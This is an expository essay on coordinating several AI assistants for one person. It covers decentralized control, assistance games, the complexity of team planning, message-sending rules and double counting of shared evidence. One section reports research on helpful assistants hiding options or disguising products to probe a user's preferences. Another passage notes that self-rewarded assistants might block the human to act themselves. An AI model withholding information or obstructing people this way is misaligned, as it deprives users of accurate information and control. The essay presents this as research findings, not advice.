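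Nayyar and colleagues prove that the last step loses nothing, since every strategy of the original team corresponds to a strategy of the coordinator with the same expected payoff, and vice versa. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) emphasize in *Decentralized stochastic control* that the coordinator is fictitious. Its calculations use only what every player knows, so every player can do them. No extra assistant has to give orders, but all the players need the same model and the same way of breaking ties, which is hard to arrange when three companies make the assistants.

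Improving one rule at a time wouldn't lead to this result. If the travel assistant's rule depends on some old detail in the common information, the calendar assistant must also remember that detail to predict what the travel assistant will do. The players can replace the whole common history with the belief b only if they all do so together.

How much the method helps depends on how much information the players share. Nayyar and colleagues allow several arrangements, as long as a protocol fixed in advance determines what the players share. The players might share everything after a delay, share everything at regular intervals, or share their actions but keep their observations private. If Maya had her three assistants exchange notes every night, they would be sharing at intervals. If she forwarded every booking confirmation to all three, they would come close to sharing only their actions.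 When the players share nothing, the coordinator has no evidence to narrow its choices and has to plan for every possibility at once.

### What private signals add

In the 2016 game, the human sees everything the assistant sees. The only private information is θ, which the human knows, so the assistant's prescription is just an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the common information result of Nayyar and colleagues to show that the game reduces to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pairing of a world state with a value of θ. There is then an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The human can calculate that belief too, so she knows what the assistant still has to learn.

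Adding assistants without private signals would change little. They would all hold the same belief, and with agreed rules they would behave like one assistant that can do several things at once. But private signals enlarge the hidden state. Suppose θ has four values, the world is fully visible, and each of two assistants has seen one signal with four possible values. The coordinator's belief then covers 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations instead of 4. After two signals each, it covers 1,024. Maya also no longer knows what either assistant believes.

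The number of prescriptions grows much faster. If every player has three actions and θ has four possible values, the human has 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions, because each one names an action for every value of θ. An assistant with no private signal has only three prescriptions, one for each action, and an assistant whose signal has four possible values has 81. After two such signals, there are 16 possible histories and 3¹⁶ prescriptions, or about 43 million, for that assistant alone.

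| Team | Joint prescriptions for a single step |
|---|---|
| Human and one assistant, no private signals | 81 × 3 = 243 |
| Human and two assistants, no private signals | 81 × 3 × 3 = 729 |
| Human and two assistants, one private signal each | 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 |
| Human and two assistants, two private signals each | about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

These figures are illustrations, and a good algorithm needn't try every combination. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the factor of 81 in the one-assistant game. During planning, the algorithm already has the assistant's planned response to each possible human action, so it can compute the human's best action for each state and value of θ directly, without listing all her rules. That would cut 243 choices to 3, and it should also cut 729 to 9, since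 two assistants without private signals also have no information that she lacks.

The shortcut depends on the human being fully informed. If the assistants have private signals, choosing her best action separately in each hidden state would let her respond to signals she hasn't seen, so the method would first have to average over those signals. If the assistants can share their signals, the signals would become common information again and the count would return to 729.

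### One action, several readers

Prescriptions also show how Maya's actions teach the assistants about θ. If everyone knows her rule γ₀, each action rules out the values of θ for which she would have acted differently. With three actions and four values of θ, at least two values must lead to the same action, so a single action can't always identify θ. Two actions in a row have nine possible combinations, enough to distinguish all four values. Every assistant that sees her act can rule out the same values, so one small sacrifice teaches them all. With two robots in the office supplies example, the person would still give up 0.04 but would gain 6.4.

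An assistant has to model how Maya would act under each value of θ, because she doesn't follow a rule that anyone has announced. The same is true in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), where a human and a robot build something together and each has a private view of the target. The robot can't update its belief about the human's target without assuming something about how people with different targets behave. Assistants from three companies may well make different assumptions about how Maya behaves.

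Suppose Maya is in Denver until the end of the week. She wants to fly home either on Friday morning or on Saturday, and her assistants put the probability of Friday at 1/4. Only the airport hotel would work for the Friday flight, but the airport hotel and a downtown one would suit her equally well for the Saturday flight. She saves the airport hotel to a folder that both her travel and calendar assistants can see.

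A literal reader assumes that she chose as if nobody were watching. Someone flying on Saturday would pick the airport hotel half the time, so the probability of Friday rises to

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4,

and the assistant still plans for Saturday. A pragmatic reader assumes that she chose with her assistants in mind. If she had wanted Saturday she would have saved the downtown hotel, which could mean nothing else, so she must want Friday.

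Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyze this difference for one robot. Their robot reasons through a chain of imagined players: a human who ignores the robot, a robot that interprets her on that assumption, a human who anticipates that robot, and a robot that interprets her with that in mind. They prove that, for a certain class of games, this one round of mutual adjustment reaches an optimal pair of strategies. In their block-building example, if the literal robot initially gives the human's true goal a probability below 1/3, it builds the wrong shape whatever she does. Maya has the same problem with a literal travel assistant, because neither choice of hotel will get her the Friday flight.

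With two assistants, it also matters whether they interpret Maya's behavior in the same way. In this example, the travel assistant chooses her flight, and the calendar assistant chooses between a Friday afternoon meeting in Boston and a Friday dinner in Denver. The result is worth 10 to Maya if both plan for the right day, 4 if both plan for the same wrong day, and 0 if they plan for different days. She saves the airport hotel only when she wants the Friday flight.

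| How they read her | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both literally | 8.5 |
| One literally, one pragmatically | 7.5 |
| Both pragmatically | 10 |

If only one company improves its assistant, Maya is worse off, because she may have a meeting in Boston while she is still in Denver. This is the record-keeping trap from the previous section, in which neither assistant can gain by changing alone.

Private evidence can also make the assistants disagree, even if both read literally. Suppose the calendar assistant has seen something that raises its initial probability of Friday to 0.4. The airport hotel then raises it to 0.57, so the calendar assistant plans for Friday, while the travel assistant stays at 0.4 and plans for Saturday. Pragmatic reading would remove this disagreement too, because an action that can mean only one thing overrides the assistants' earlier beliefs, unless one of them had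 ruled out the truth. A shared convention for interpreting Maya is therefore more valuable with several assistants than with one, but it works only if Maya knows and uses it.

Such conventions can be hard to guess. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro considers using a light to tell its partner "cat" or "dog". It finds no inherent reason for either mapping but guesses that light on would usually mean cat, then weighs a possible 10 points for being understood against a guaranteed 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that computing the best pair of policies doesn't settle how two players will arrive at that pair without agreeing on it first.

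The assistants can also learn from each other's actions if they interpret them carefully. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns against an assistant treating its own behavior as evidence about the human. If it has done nothing so far, it might wrongly conclude that she must want something that requires no help. An assistant can make a similar mistake about another assistant's inaction. If the travel assistant hasn't booked Maya's trip, it may know that she isn't going, or nobody may have told it about the trip. The calendar assistant can't tell which without knowing how the travel assistant decides whether to book.

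### When a helpful assistant hides something

Emmons and colleagues found several reasons why an assistant that shares Maya's goal might still keep information from her. They define interference as an action that gives the human a less informative observation than some other action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate payoff.

One reason an assistant may hide information is that it knows something it can't say. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks for a list of the ten versions of a software package and will install one that appears on it. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, so its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. This removes information if the action is judged on its own. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the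 shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when the assistant's policy is judged as a whole. If the assistant has no private information, or can send the human unlimited messages, it never has to hide anything, even when each action is judged on its own.

Another reason is to find out what she wants. When a person chooses between two computers with similar processors, her choice doesn't show whether she would prefer a different kind of machine. An assistant could disguise one of them as that other kind and see which she picks. It would not need to do this if she and the assistant could talk freely.

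The remaining reason is human error, which communication can't fully prevent. Suppose the better of two options is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary only identifies the better option. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model of imperfect choice, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. With the model's rationality parameter set to 1, the person earns 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. The gap is small and comes from the model's assumption about when people make mistakes, so it is weak support for hiding details.

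In a simulation with five products, the human saw half of each product's value, and the assistant saw the other half for some of them. The best number of products for the assistant to hide grew with its private knowledge, until hiding more would have lost too much of what the human knew. When the assistant had no private knowledge, each product it hid reduced the payoff.

None of this work includes a second assistant, and adding one creates a further problem. For example, the travel assistant might leave a $380 flight off Maya's list because she would miss her connection, so she pays $460 for another one. The money assistant, which knows about the cheaper flight, then concludes that she doesn't care much about price. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate beliefs despite interference. By the same reasoning, the money assistant could interpret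 Maya's purchase correctly if it knew how the travel assistant filters its lists.

### What works with one assistant

For a long time, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled a much larger one, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built little or nothing. The shared reward depended partly on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the house was sometimes wrong, so early in training the assistants mainly learned not to place or break blocks.

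AssistanceZero separates learning what the person wants from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts the goal and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about 4 actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it removed similar wrong blocks after they had removed one or two themselves.

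The method doesn't extend easily to several assistants. It relies on the fact that, once the human's policy is fixed, a single assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. Fixing Maya's policy would still leave her three assistants in a Dec-POMDP with one another. The shared reward would probably be noisier too, since it would depend on more players. *AssistanceZero* tried rewarding an assistant only for its own actions, which reduces noise, but cautions that such an assistant might stop the human from doing things so that it can do them itself. Three assistants trained this way would have the same incentive to block one another's actions.

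AssistanceZero also needs a good model of the human, and its simulated human came from 18 recorded building sessions with five people. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human and the assistant instead learn to work together over many rounds, and both see the payoff after each one. The paper's algorithms are guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

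Progress toward that level is slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the average shortfall halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If the human and the assistant start with a shared code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it. The guarantee is also demanding for the human, who has to follow an algorithm of her own and change her way of acting only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. With three assistants, all of them would have to adjust to each such change, and all three suppliers would have to build in the same code.

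## The difficulty of joint planning and the value of a message

A clever algorithm might skip nearly all of the 531,441 joint prescriptions counted earlier, so their number doesn't prove that planning for several assistants is hard. Complexity theorists have worked out the limits of such shortcuts by studying how fast the computation must grow with the size of the problem, in the worst case and with the best possible algorithm.

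### Planning without messages

Theorists count a problem as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. They call this class of problems P. Harder problems go by these names:

- An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Making a school timetable is a familiar example. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also has solutions that are easy to check.) Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and nobody has proved that none exists.
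- A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known algorithms take exponential time, so a slightly larger problem may take twice as long.
- A NEXP-complete problem is one of the hardest whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long. No polynomial-time algorithm exists, and any algorithm probably needs doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 5, 2⁵ is only 32, but 2 to the power of 32 is about 4.3 billion.

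Team problems are hard even when everybody acts only once. In *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) began with what they called silent coordination, in which each decider sees a signal and chooses an action, and only some combinations of actions are satisfactory. They asked how hard it is to determine whether some set of rules always produces a satisfactory combination. This is easy for two deciders with two choices each, but it becomes NP-complete if one of them has a third choice or if a third decider joins. Finding the rules with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard even for two deciders with two choices each.

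Suppose Maya's travel and money assistants each see one of 20 signals and then decide whether to buy something. Each has 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million, so there are about a trillion pairs of rules. A single assistant that saw both signals could choose the best of four combinations of actions separately for each of the 400 pairs of signals, considering 1,600 options in all. Two assistants can't do this, because each must respond to its own signal in the same way whatever the other has seen. Tsitsiklis and Athans point out that person-by-person optimal rules are relatively easy to find. However, no simple test shows whether such rules are also team-optimal.

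Problems that unfold over time are even harder. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, whereas the single-agent version, a POMDP, is PSPACE-complete.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square of a large grid and names a tile for it. The pair loses a point if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules, for instance by clashing when the squares are neighbors. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the entire grid. A task that is short to describe can therefore require an enormous plan. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, 40 coin flips are enough to pick both squares, but the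 plan has to cover more than a million.

These are worst-case results, and some kinds of problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the difficulty drops to NP-complete if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the problem and its own observations, and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. It also finds that some of these problems are in P if the agents have a single common goal and every action costs the same. Giving Maya's assistants tasks that don't affect one another should therefore make planning easier, as well as prevent conflicts.

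### What free messages change

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the Dec-POMDP. In their model, each step has two halves. The agents make their observations, exchange messages and update their beliefs, and only then act. Each agent needs one policy for messages and another for actions. The team's payoff for the step is

u(s, a) − c(s, m),

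where m is the set of messages and c is what they cost. A message has no value of its own. It can help only by changing what somebody does later.

The difficulty of planning depends on this cost and on how much the agents can see.

| | Each agent can identify the state | The agents could identify it by pooling what they see | Even pooling would leave doubt | Nobody sees anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
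| No messages | P | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Messages may have a cost | P | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

Maya's assistants usually belong in the third column, because even their combined evidence leaves some doubt about what she wants. In that column, free messages reduce joint planning from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

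Pynadath and Tambe's proof begins by showing that, if messages are free, reporting everything is never worse than any other policy. Suppose the assistants have agreed that the calendar assistant will report only cancelled trips. If it sends everything it has seen instead, the travel assistant can work out which report it would have received under the old agreement and act as it would have then. The same argument works if the old policy was to stay silent, or even to lie. Full disclosure can therefore match any other policy, and it may allow a better result.

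When the assistants have told each other everything they observe, they all hold the same information. They can then follow one plan, which a single planner could make if it saw all the observations and chose all the actions. The team's problem is therefore an ordinary POMDP, no harder than a single planner's.

The table's middle row, for costly messages, has the same entries as the row for no messages because it has to cover every possible cost, including costs so high that nobody would ever send anything. The match doesn't mean that a small cost removes the benefit of sending messages.

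A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes messages arrive instantly, lose no information, use no resources and are fully understood. Real assistants' messages meet none of these conditions. The airline's confirmation of Maya's Denver flight reached the travel assistant two minutes after the assistant had booked another flight. A summary can leave out an important detail. Messages also use computing time, and they may give one company information that Maya had shared only with another.

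Understanding the message is probably the hardest condition to meet. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) lists failure to use a message correctly as one reason language models make poor joint predictions. Sending more information doesn't necessarily help. In the setting of *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent that receives the sender's full context has to find the relevant part again within its own limited budget. The proof that telling everything is never worse relies on the receiver being able to ignore surplus information without any loss, which a language model may not be able to do.

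### When an action is also a message

Assistants can also inform each other through what they do. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much this complicates planning, with the problem mentioned earlier whose best rules aren't linear. Two deciders try to bring a number x to zero. One of them sees x exactly and can shift it by a₁, at a cost. The other then sees the shifted number with some noise added, and can shift it again by a₂ for free. They want to minimize the expected value of

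k²a₁² + (x + a₁ + a₂)².

In the standard version, x has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the noise has standard deviation 1, and k is 0.2. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) calculate the cost of several strategies, assuming the other decider responds well to each.

| What the informed decider does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cancels x completely | 1.00 |
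| Nothing | 0.962 |
| Follows the best linear rule | 0.960 |
| Moves the number to 4 if x is positive and to −4 if it is negative | Less than 0.375 |

Moving the number to 4 or −4 works because the informed decider uses its action as a code. The other decider only has to distinguish two values, which are far enough apart that noise rarely causes a mistake. The moves are also fairly small, since x is about 4 away from zero on average. If the other decider knew x, it could cancel it exactly, and the total penalty would be zero because its own moves aren't penalized.

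An assistant might do something similar with Maya's calendar. Suppose the calendar assistant knows exactly which hours she will be away, but the travel assistant sees only roughly which parts of the day are blocked. The calendar assistant could block whole days, which would waste some of her time but make the dates of the trip hard to misread.

Under Ho and Chu's condition, described earlier, assistants have no reason to use such codes, because an assistant that already knows everything the other knew can learn nothing from the other's actions. Theorists call such information partially nested. Maya's hotel booking would have met the condition if the money assistant had received the evidence behind the booking along with the charge.

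Researchers had looked for an exact solution to Witsenhausen's problem for decades. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved when linear rules are best and why nobody had found a simple formula for the other cases. With noise of standard deviation 1, linear rules are best if x has a standard deviation of ½ or less. Above that, they are best only if k is at or above a threshold that rises toward 2 as x becomes more uncertain. In the standard version, the threshold is about 1.98 and k is only 0.2, so linear rules are not best. Signaling through actions is therefore worthwhile when there is much to communicate and the penalty for acting is small.

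Below the threshold, no finite set of polynomial pieces can describe the informed decider's best rule exactly. Simple rules can still do quite well, as the two-value code shows, but general guarantees are hard to get. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) considers a version with whole numbers and arbitrary probabilities, in which x has n possible values. It shows that even guaranteeing a cost within a factor of nearly n² of the best is NP-hard. This result doesn't cover the original problem, which uses bell curves.

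Zhu and Başar also added a third decider to the chain and limited the first two to linear rules. They found three arrangements that no small adjustment improves. In one, the first decider does nearly all the work. In another, the first two share it, and in the third, they leave almost all of it to the last decider. As Zhu and Başar varied the uncertainty about x, the best arrangement changed abruptly twice. If chains of assistants behave the same way, a slight change in Maya's circumstances could call for quite a different division of labor.

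### When a message is worth sending

If messages have a cost, an assistant needs a rule for deciding when to send one. The basic rule is to send message m if

E[u | send m] − E[u | stay silent] ≥ cost of m.

In the examples with quadratic losses, the left-hand side can be zero when the assistants' actions add up, and large when they have to match. The left-hand side depends on what the receiver would do without the message, so the sender has to consider what the receiver might already know.

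Take the Lisbon ticket again. The calendar assistant has read Maya's email about swapping weeks of leave. With the probabilities used earlier, the email lowers its own estimate that she puts price first from 0.5 to 0.25. It doesn't know whether the money assistant has seen her cancel subscriptions, but given the email, the probability is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3.

| What the money assistant has seen | Probability | What it buys if nobody tells it about the email | Gain from telling it |
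|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled subscriptions | 0.3 | The non-refundable ticket | $60 |
| No cancellations | 0.7 | The changeable ticket | $0 |

The expected gain is 0.3 × $60, or $18. The calendar assistant should send the message if it costs a few cents, but not if Maya would pay more than $18 to keep her work email private. A shorter message, saying only that her dates in June are uncertain, might keep most of the gain and reveal much less.

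The expected gain from sending the message also depends on timing and context. It falls to $12 if there is a one-in-three chance that the money assistant will buy before the message arrives, and rises to $60 if the calendar assistant can see that the money assistant is about to buy the non-refundable ticket.

Once the assistants know each other's rules, they can also learn from silence. Suppose the money assistant has seen the cancelled subscriptions and knows that the calendar assistant would always report an email like Maya's. If it hears nothing, its estimate of the probability that she puts price first rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and the expected advantage of the non-refundable ticket rises from $10 to $40. A lost message is therefore worse than no agreement, because the money assistant will take the silence as reassurance.

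*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) finds that this kind of signaling can make planning hard again. To avoid this, it considers only communication rules that depend on common information. A fixed nightly exchange would qualify, but a rule to report whatever seems important wouldn't.

Recent work on language-model agents weighs the benefits of a message against its drawbacks in the same basic way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises sending a message only if the expected improvement in the receiver's task is worth more than the tokens (units of text) the message uses. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) weighs messages similarly and also gives more valuable ones better protection against loss. For Maya, counting only tokens would probably lead to too many messages, because tokens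 matter little compared with her privacy or the receiver's limited attention. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* comes closer to what she needs, since it subtracts the burden of communication from the receiver's gain.

Applying the rule exactly takes a lot of computation. Pynadath and Tambe derived a version for an agent that has just learned that its team has reached a goal and must decide whether to tell its teammates. The agent has to consider every possible future and every history that fits its evidence, since each history implies different beliefs for its teammates. With ten states, ten combinations of observations and five steps, there could be 100⁵, or 10 billion, sequences.

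### Joint intentions and STEAM

Simpler rules avoid this calculation. In joint intentions theory, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990, team members commit themselves to a shared goal. A member that privately comes to believe the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must make sure that everybody knows it, and knows that everybody knows it. Nicholas Jennings put this into practice with agents that announced that the team had reached a goal as soon as they believed it had, whatever resources the message took.

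Milind Tambe's STEAM system is more selective. It sends the message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that some members will notice that the goal is achieved while others don't, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion, and C_c is the cost of the message.

Suppose the calendar assistant has booked Maya's flight to Denver, and there is a 20 percent chance that the travel assistant won't notice. If it doesn't, the confusion would cost her $150 on average. Jennings's rule always sends a message. STEAM sends one if it costs less than $30, which is 20 percent of $150. The full rule could also account for details that are missing from these averages. For example, a message would be worth much less if Maya had just switched the travel assistant off for the week.

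Pynadath and Tambe compared these rules in a simulation with two helicopters. An escort destroys an enemy radar and can then report this to a transport, which flies low and at half speed until it knows the radar is gone. They tested 121 combinations of the penalty for sending a message and how easily the transport could see for itself that the radar was gone. The table shows how much lower each rule's payoff was than that of their version of the full rule.

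| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never send | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always send (Jennings) | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low estimate of C_mt | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium estimate of C_mt | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always sending was no better on average than never sending. Jennings's rule sent too many messages when the penalty for sending was high and the transport would probably have seen the destruction anyway. STEAM, with the medium estimate, sent too many when the penalty was high and the transport was unlikely to notice by itself, because its fixed penalty for confusion gave that risk too much weight in those cases. The full rule took into account how far the transport still had to fly, so it sent a message despite a high penalty if most of the journey remained, and sent none near the end.

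When the transport was likely to see for itself that the radar was gone, a complete search of all policies found a better one, in which the escort waited one step after destroying the radar and sent a message only if the transport was still flying slowly. If Maya's calendar assistant could see the travel assistant's searches, it could similarly send a message only when a search for flights to Denver began. However, the complete search gained only 0.011 on average and took more than 150 minutes, compared with under five seconds for the full rule. Today's computers would be much faster, but the gap would grow with larger problems. The simulation also involved only one message about one fact, so it provides little evidence of how these rules would work for assistants that exchange messages all day.

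### Planning approximately

Exact planning is feasible only for small or specially structured problems, so researchers look for good approximations. No algorithm can exactly solve every problem that has no fixed end, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method for coming within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

Limiting what each agent remembers can make planning less work. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives each agent a small number of internal states in place of its full history, which keeps the running time polynomial in the sizes of the agents' individual parts of the problem. It also found that two large test problems, about pushing boxes and driving Mars rovers, were simpler than a much smaller one, because the agents could do well without remembering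 anything. A problem's size can thus be a poor guide to its difficulty. An agent may need little memory to pay Maya's bills, but the Lisbon purchase could depend on an email from weeks before.

Another approach is to improve one agent's plan at a time while holding the others fixed. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) uses this approach to solve large problems, but only when the starting state is the sole uncertainty, so it would not work for airfares that change at random. Changing one plan at a time can also leave a team stuck, as it did when Maya's assistants both kept records in the spreadsheet.

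Agents can avoid that problem by planning jointly from their common information. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) proposes a method in which every agent explores possible futures from the same shared history, using the same random numbers. The agents therefore arrive at the same prescriptions without exchanging messages, and with enough computation these prescriptions approach the team optimum.

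Multi-agent reinforcement learning scales to larger teams but gives up such guarantees. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using systems small enough for a single planner to solve almost perfectly. Each system had four components that wear out, with one agent to inspect and repair each component. When the system needed all four components, the learned policies cost on average 0.3 percent more than the near-optimal plan. When any one component was enough, they cost on average 10.3 percent more, and the best algorithm's policies cost 6.3 percent more.

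Redundancy made coordination harder because an agent's best choice depended more on what the others were doing. If one working component is enough, a repair may be a waste when another agent is already making one, but one of them still has to do it. Maya's trip to Denver has the same structure, since she needs one flight and two of her assistants can book it.

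## Combining what the assistants know about the person

The planning methods above assume that the assistants can turn whatever they exchange into one correct belief about Maya. If each piece of evidence is independent given θ, this takes only multiplication. Write the belief as the odds that she puts price first. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if she puts price first, divided by its probability if she puts flexibility first:

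new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

In the Lisbon example, the cancelled subscriptions have a ratio of 3 and the email about swapping leave has a ratio of 1/3, so their product is 1 and the odds stay even. The hard part is counting each piece of evidence exactly once.

### Counting one email twice

Suppose Maya has forwarded her travel and money assistants the same email, in which she complains to a friend about the cost of her last vacation. The complaint favors, by 4 to 1, the conclusion that she cares more about price than flexibility. The travel assistant has also seen her search for tickets that she can change, which favors the opposite conclusion by 3 to 1. (The figures in this and the later examples about Maya are illustrative.) The two assistants then merge their conclusions by multiplying their odds.

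| | Odds that she puts price first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Money assistant (email only) | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Travel assistant (email and search) | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| The two conclusions multiplied | 16 to 3 | 84% |
| All the evidence, counted once | 4 to 3 | 57% |

The merged conclusion is more confident than either assistant was, even though the only evidence they don't share points the other way. The mistake also changes what they buy. With the payoffs used earlier, the non-refundable ticket is the better choice only if the probability that Maya puts price first is above 71 percent. Buying it loses $40 on average at 57 percent but seems to gain $36 at 84 percent.

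Further exchanges make this worse. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that take turns sending each other their estimates, with each robot treating what it receives as independent. It calls the result circular reasoning. If two assistants that had seen only Maya's email did the same, one of them would reach odds of 1,024 to 1 after three messages.

One remedy is to multiply the assistants' odds together and divide by the odds that follow from the shared information alone. Here that gives 4 × 4/3 ÷ 4, or 4 to 3, which is correct. With n assistants, this takes n − 1 divisions. The shared information includes the prior, so assistants that start from anything other than even odds need the correction even if they have never read the same message.

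*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* tested this rule with three agents that each had a private sensor reading and saw the result of a shared inspection. With both Qwen models it tried, the rule recovered the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of evidence. But the agents' private readings were independent given the truth, and the experimenters knew exactly what evidence the agents had in common, which Maya's assistants would often have to guess.

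Sending the evidence is usually simpler. If the travel assistant reports the search instead of its 57 percent probability, the money assistant can multiply its own odds by 1/3 and get the right answer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) similarly recommends that robots combining sensor data exchange "innovations", the differences between what a robot measured and what it expected, because these are closer to independent than the robots' complete beliefs.

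### Tracking where evidence came from

Sending evidence doesn't help if the receiver can't recognize it as evidence it already has. The travel assistant might summarize Maya's email as "she found her last trip too expensive", and the money assistant might mistake this for a second complaint. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method using only the reports can reliably distinguish copies of one source from independent confirmation, because both can produce identical reports.

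Bara also measured the damage, using more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read synthetic documents. The calculated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time with one report from one document, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports from the same document, merged as though they were independent. The problem disappeared when the number of documents rose to 16 and the number of reports stayed fixed.

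A filter that grouped similar-looking reports was a poor substitute for knowing their sources. The number of groups it found changed by about 1.4 on average when the reports' appearance changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of true sources changed fourfold.

Several readings of one document can still add something, since one reader may catch what another missed. If the readers' errors follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, then k readings are worth

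k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.72 between repeated readings by the same model, which makes 32 readings worth about 1.4. Maya's three assistants may run on different models and make less similar mistakes, but they would still share any mistake in the email itself.

When nobody can trace the sources, engineers use cautious rules. One of these, covariance intersection, combines two estimates by averaging their precisions (one divided by the variance) instead of adding them:

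1/v = ω/v_A + (1 − ω)/v_B, with ω between 0 and 1.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent would reduce the variance to 0.5, which is unjustified if one is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

A comparable rule for probabilities averages the log odds. With equal weights, it puts the probability that Maya prefers a low price at 70 percent, just low enough that the assistants don't buy the non-refundable ticket. But the rule is too cautious when signals are independent. Two independent signals of 4 to 1 would justify 94 percent, and the rule would stay at 80.

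A seemingly easy alternative, telling a language model to count each source once, is right only when a source's reports depend completely on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on 2,976 small problems with two sources and three reports from each. They varied how closely the reports from one source depended on each other, and told the models how strong the dependence was. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when there was no dependence, one when dependence was complete, and 1.7 and 1.3 at the levels in between.

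When the reports were actually independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction every time, and their answers got worse by almost exactly the amount expected of a model that was right without it. GPT-6 Luna rarely followed it exactly but improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The best current models can therefore weigh related reports well if they know how the reports are related, and a blunt rule may only make them discard evidence. Maya's assistants would rarely know how the reports are related unless somebody recorded it.

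### Agreement through tentative decisions

Assistants can sometimes combine their evidence without showing it to each other. In *Convergence and Asymptotic Agreement in Distributed Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984) studied agents that share a goal and a prior but have different observations. Each agent repeatedly announces the tentative decision that is best given what it knows, then reconsiders after hearing the others' decisions. Under fairly general conditions, their decisions converge.

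This doesn't cause double counting, because the listener infers from the choice what the speaker must have seen. In the original Lisbon example, the money assistant has seen the cancelled subscriptions and the calendar assistant has seen the email about leave. Suppose each knows what the other might have seen, and both announce a choice of ticket in every round.

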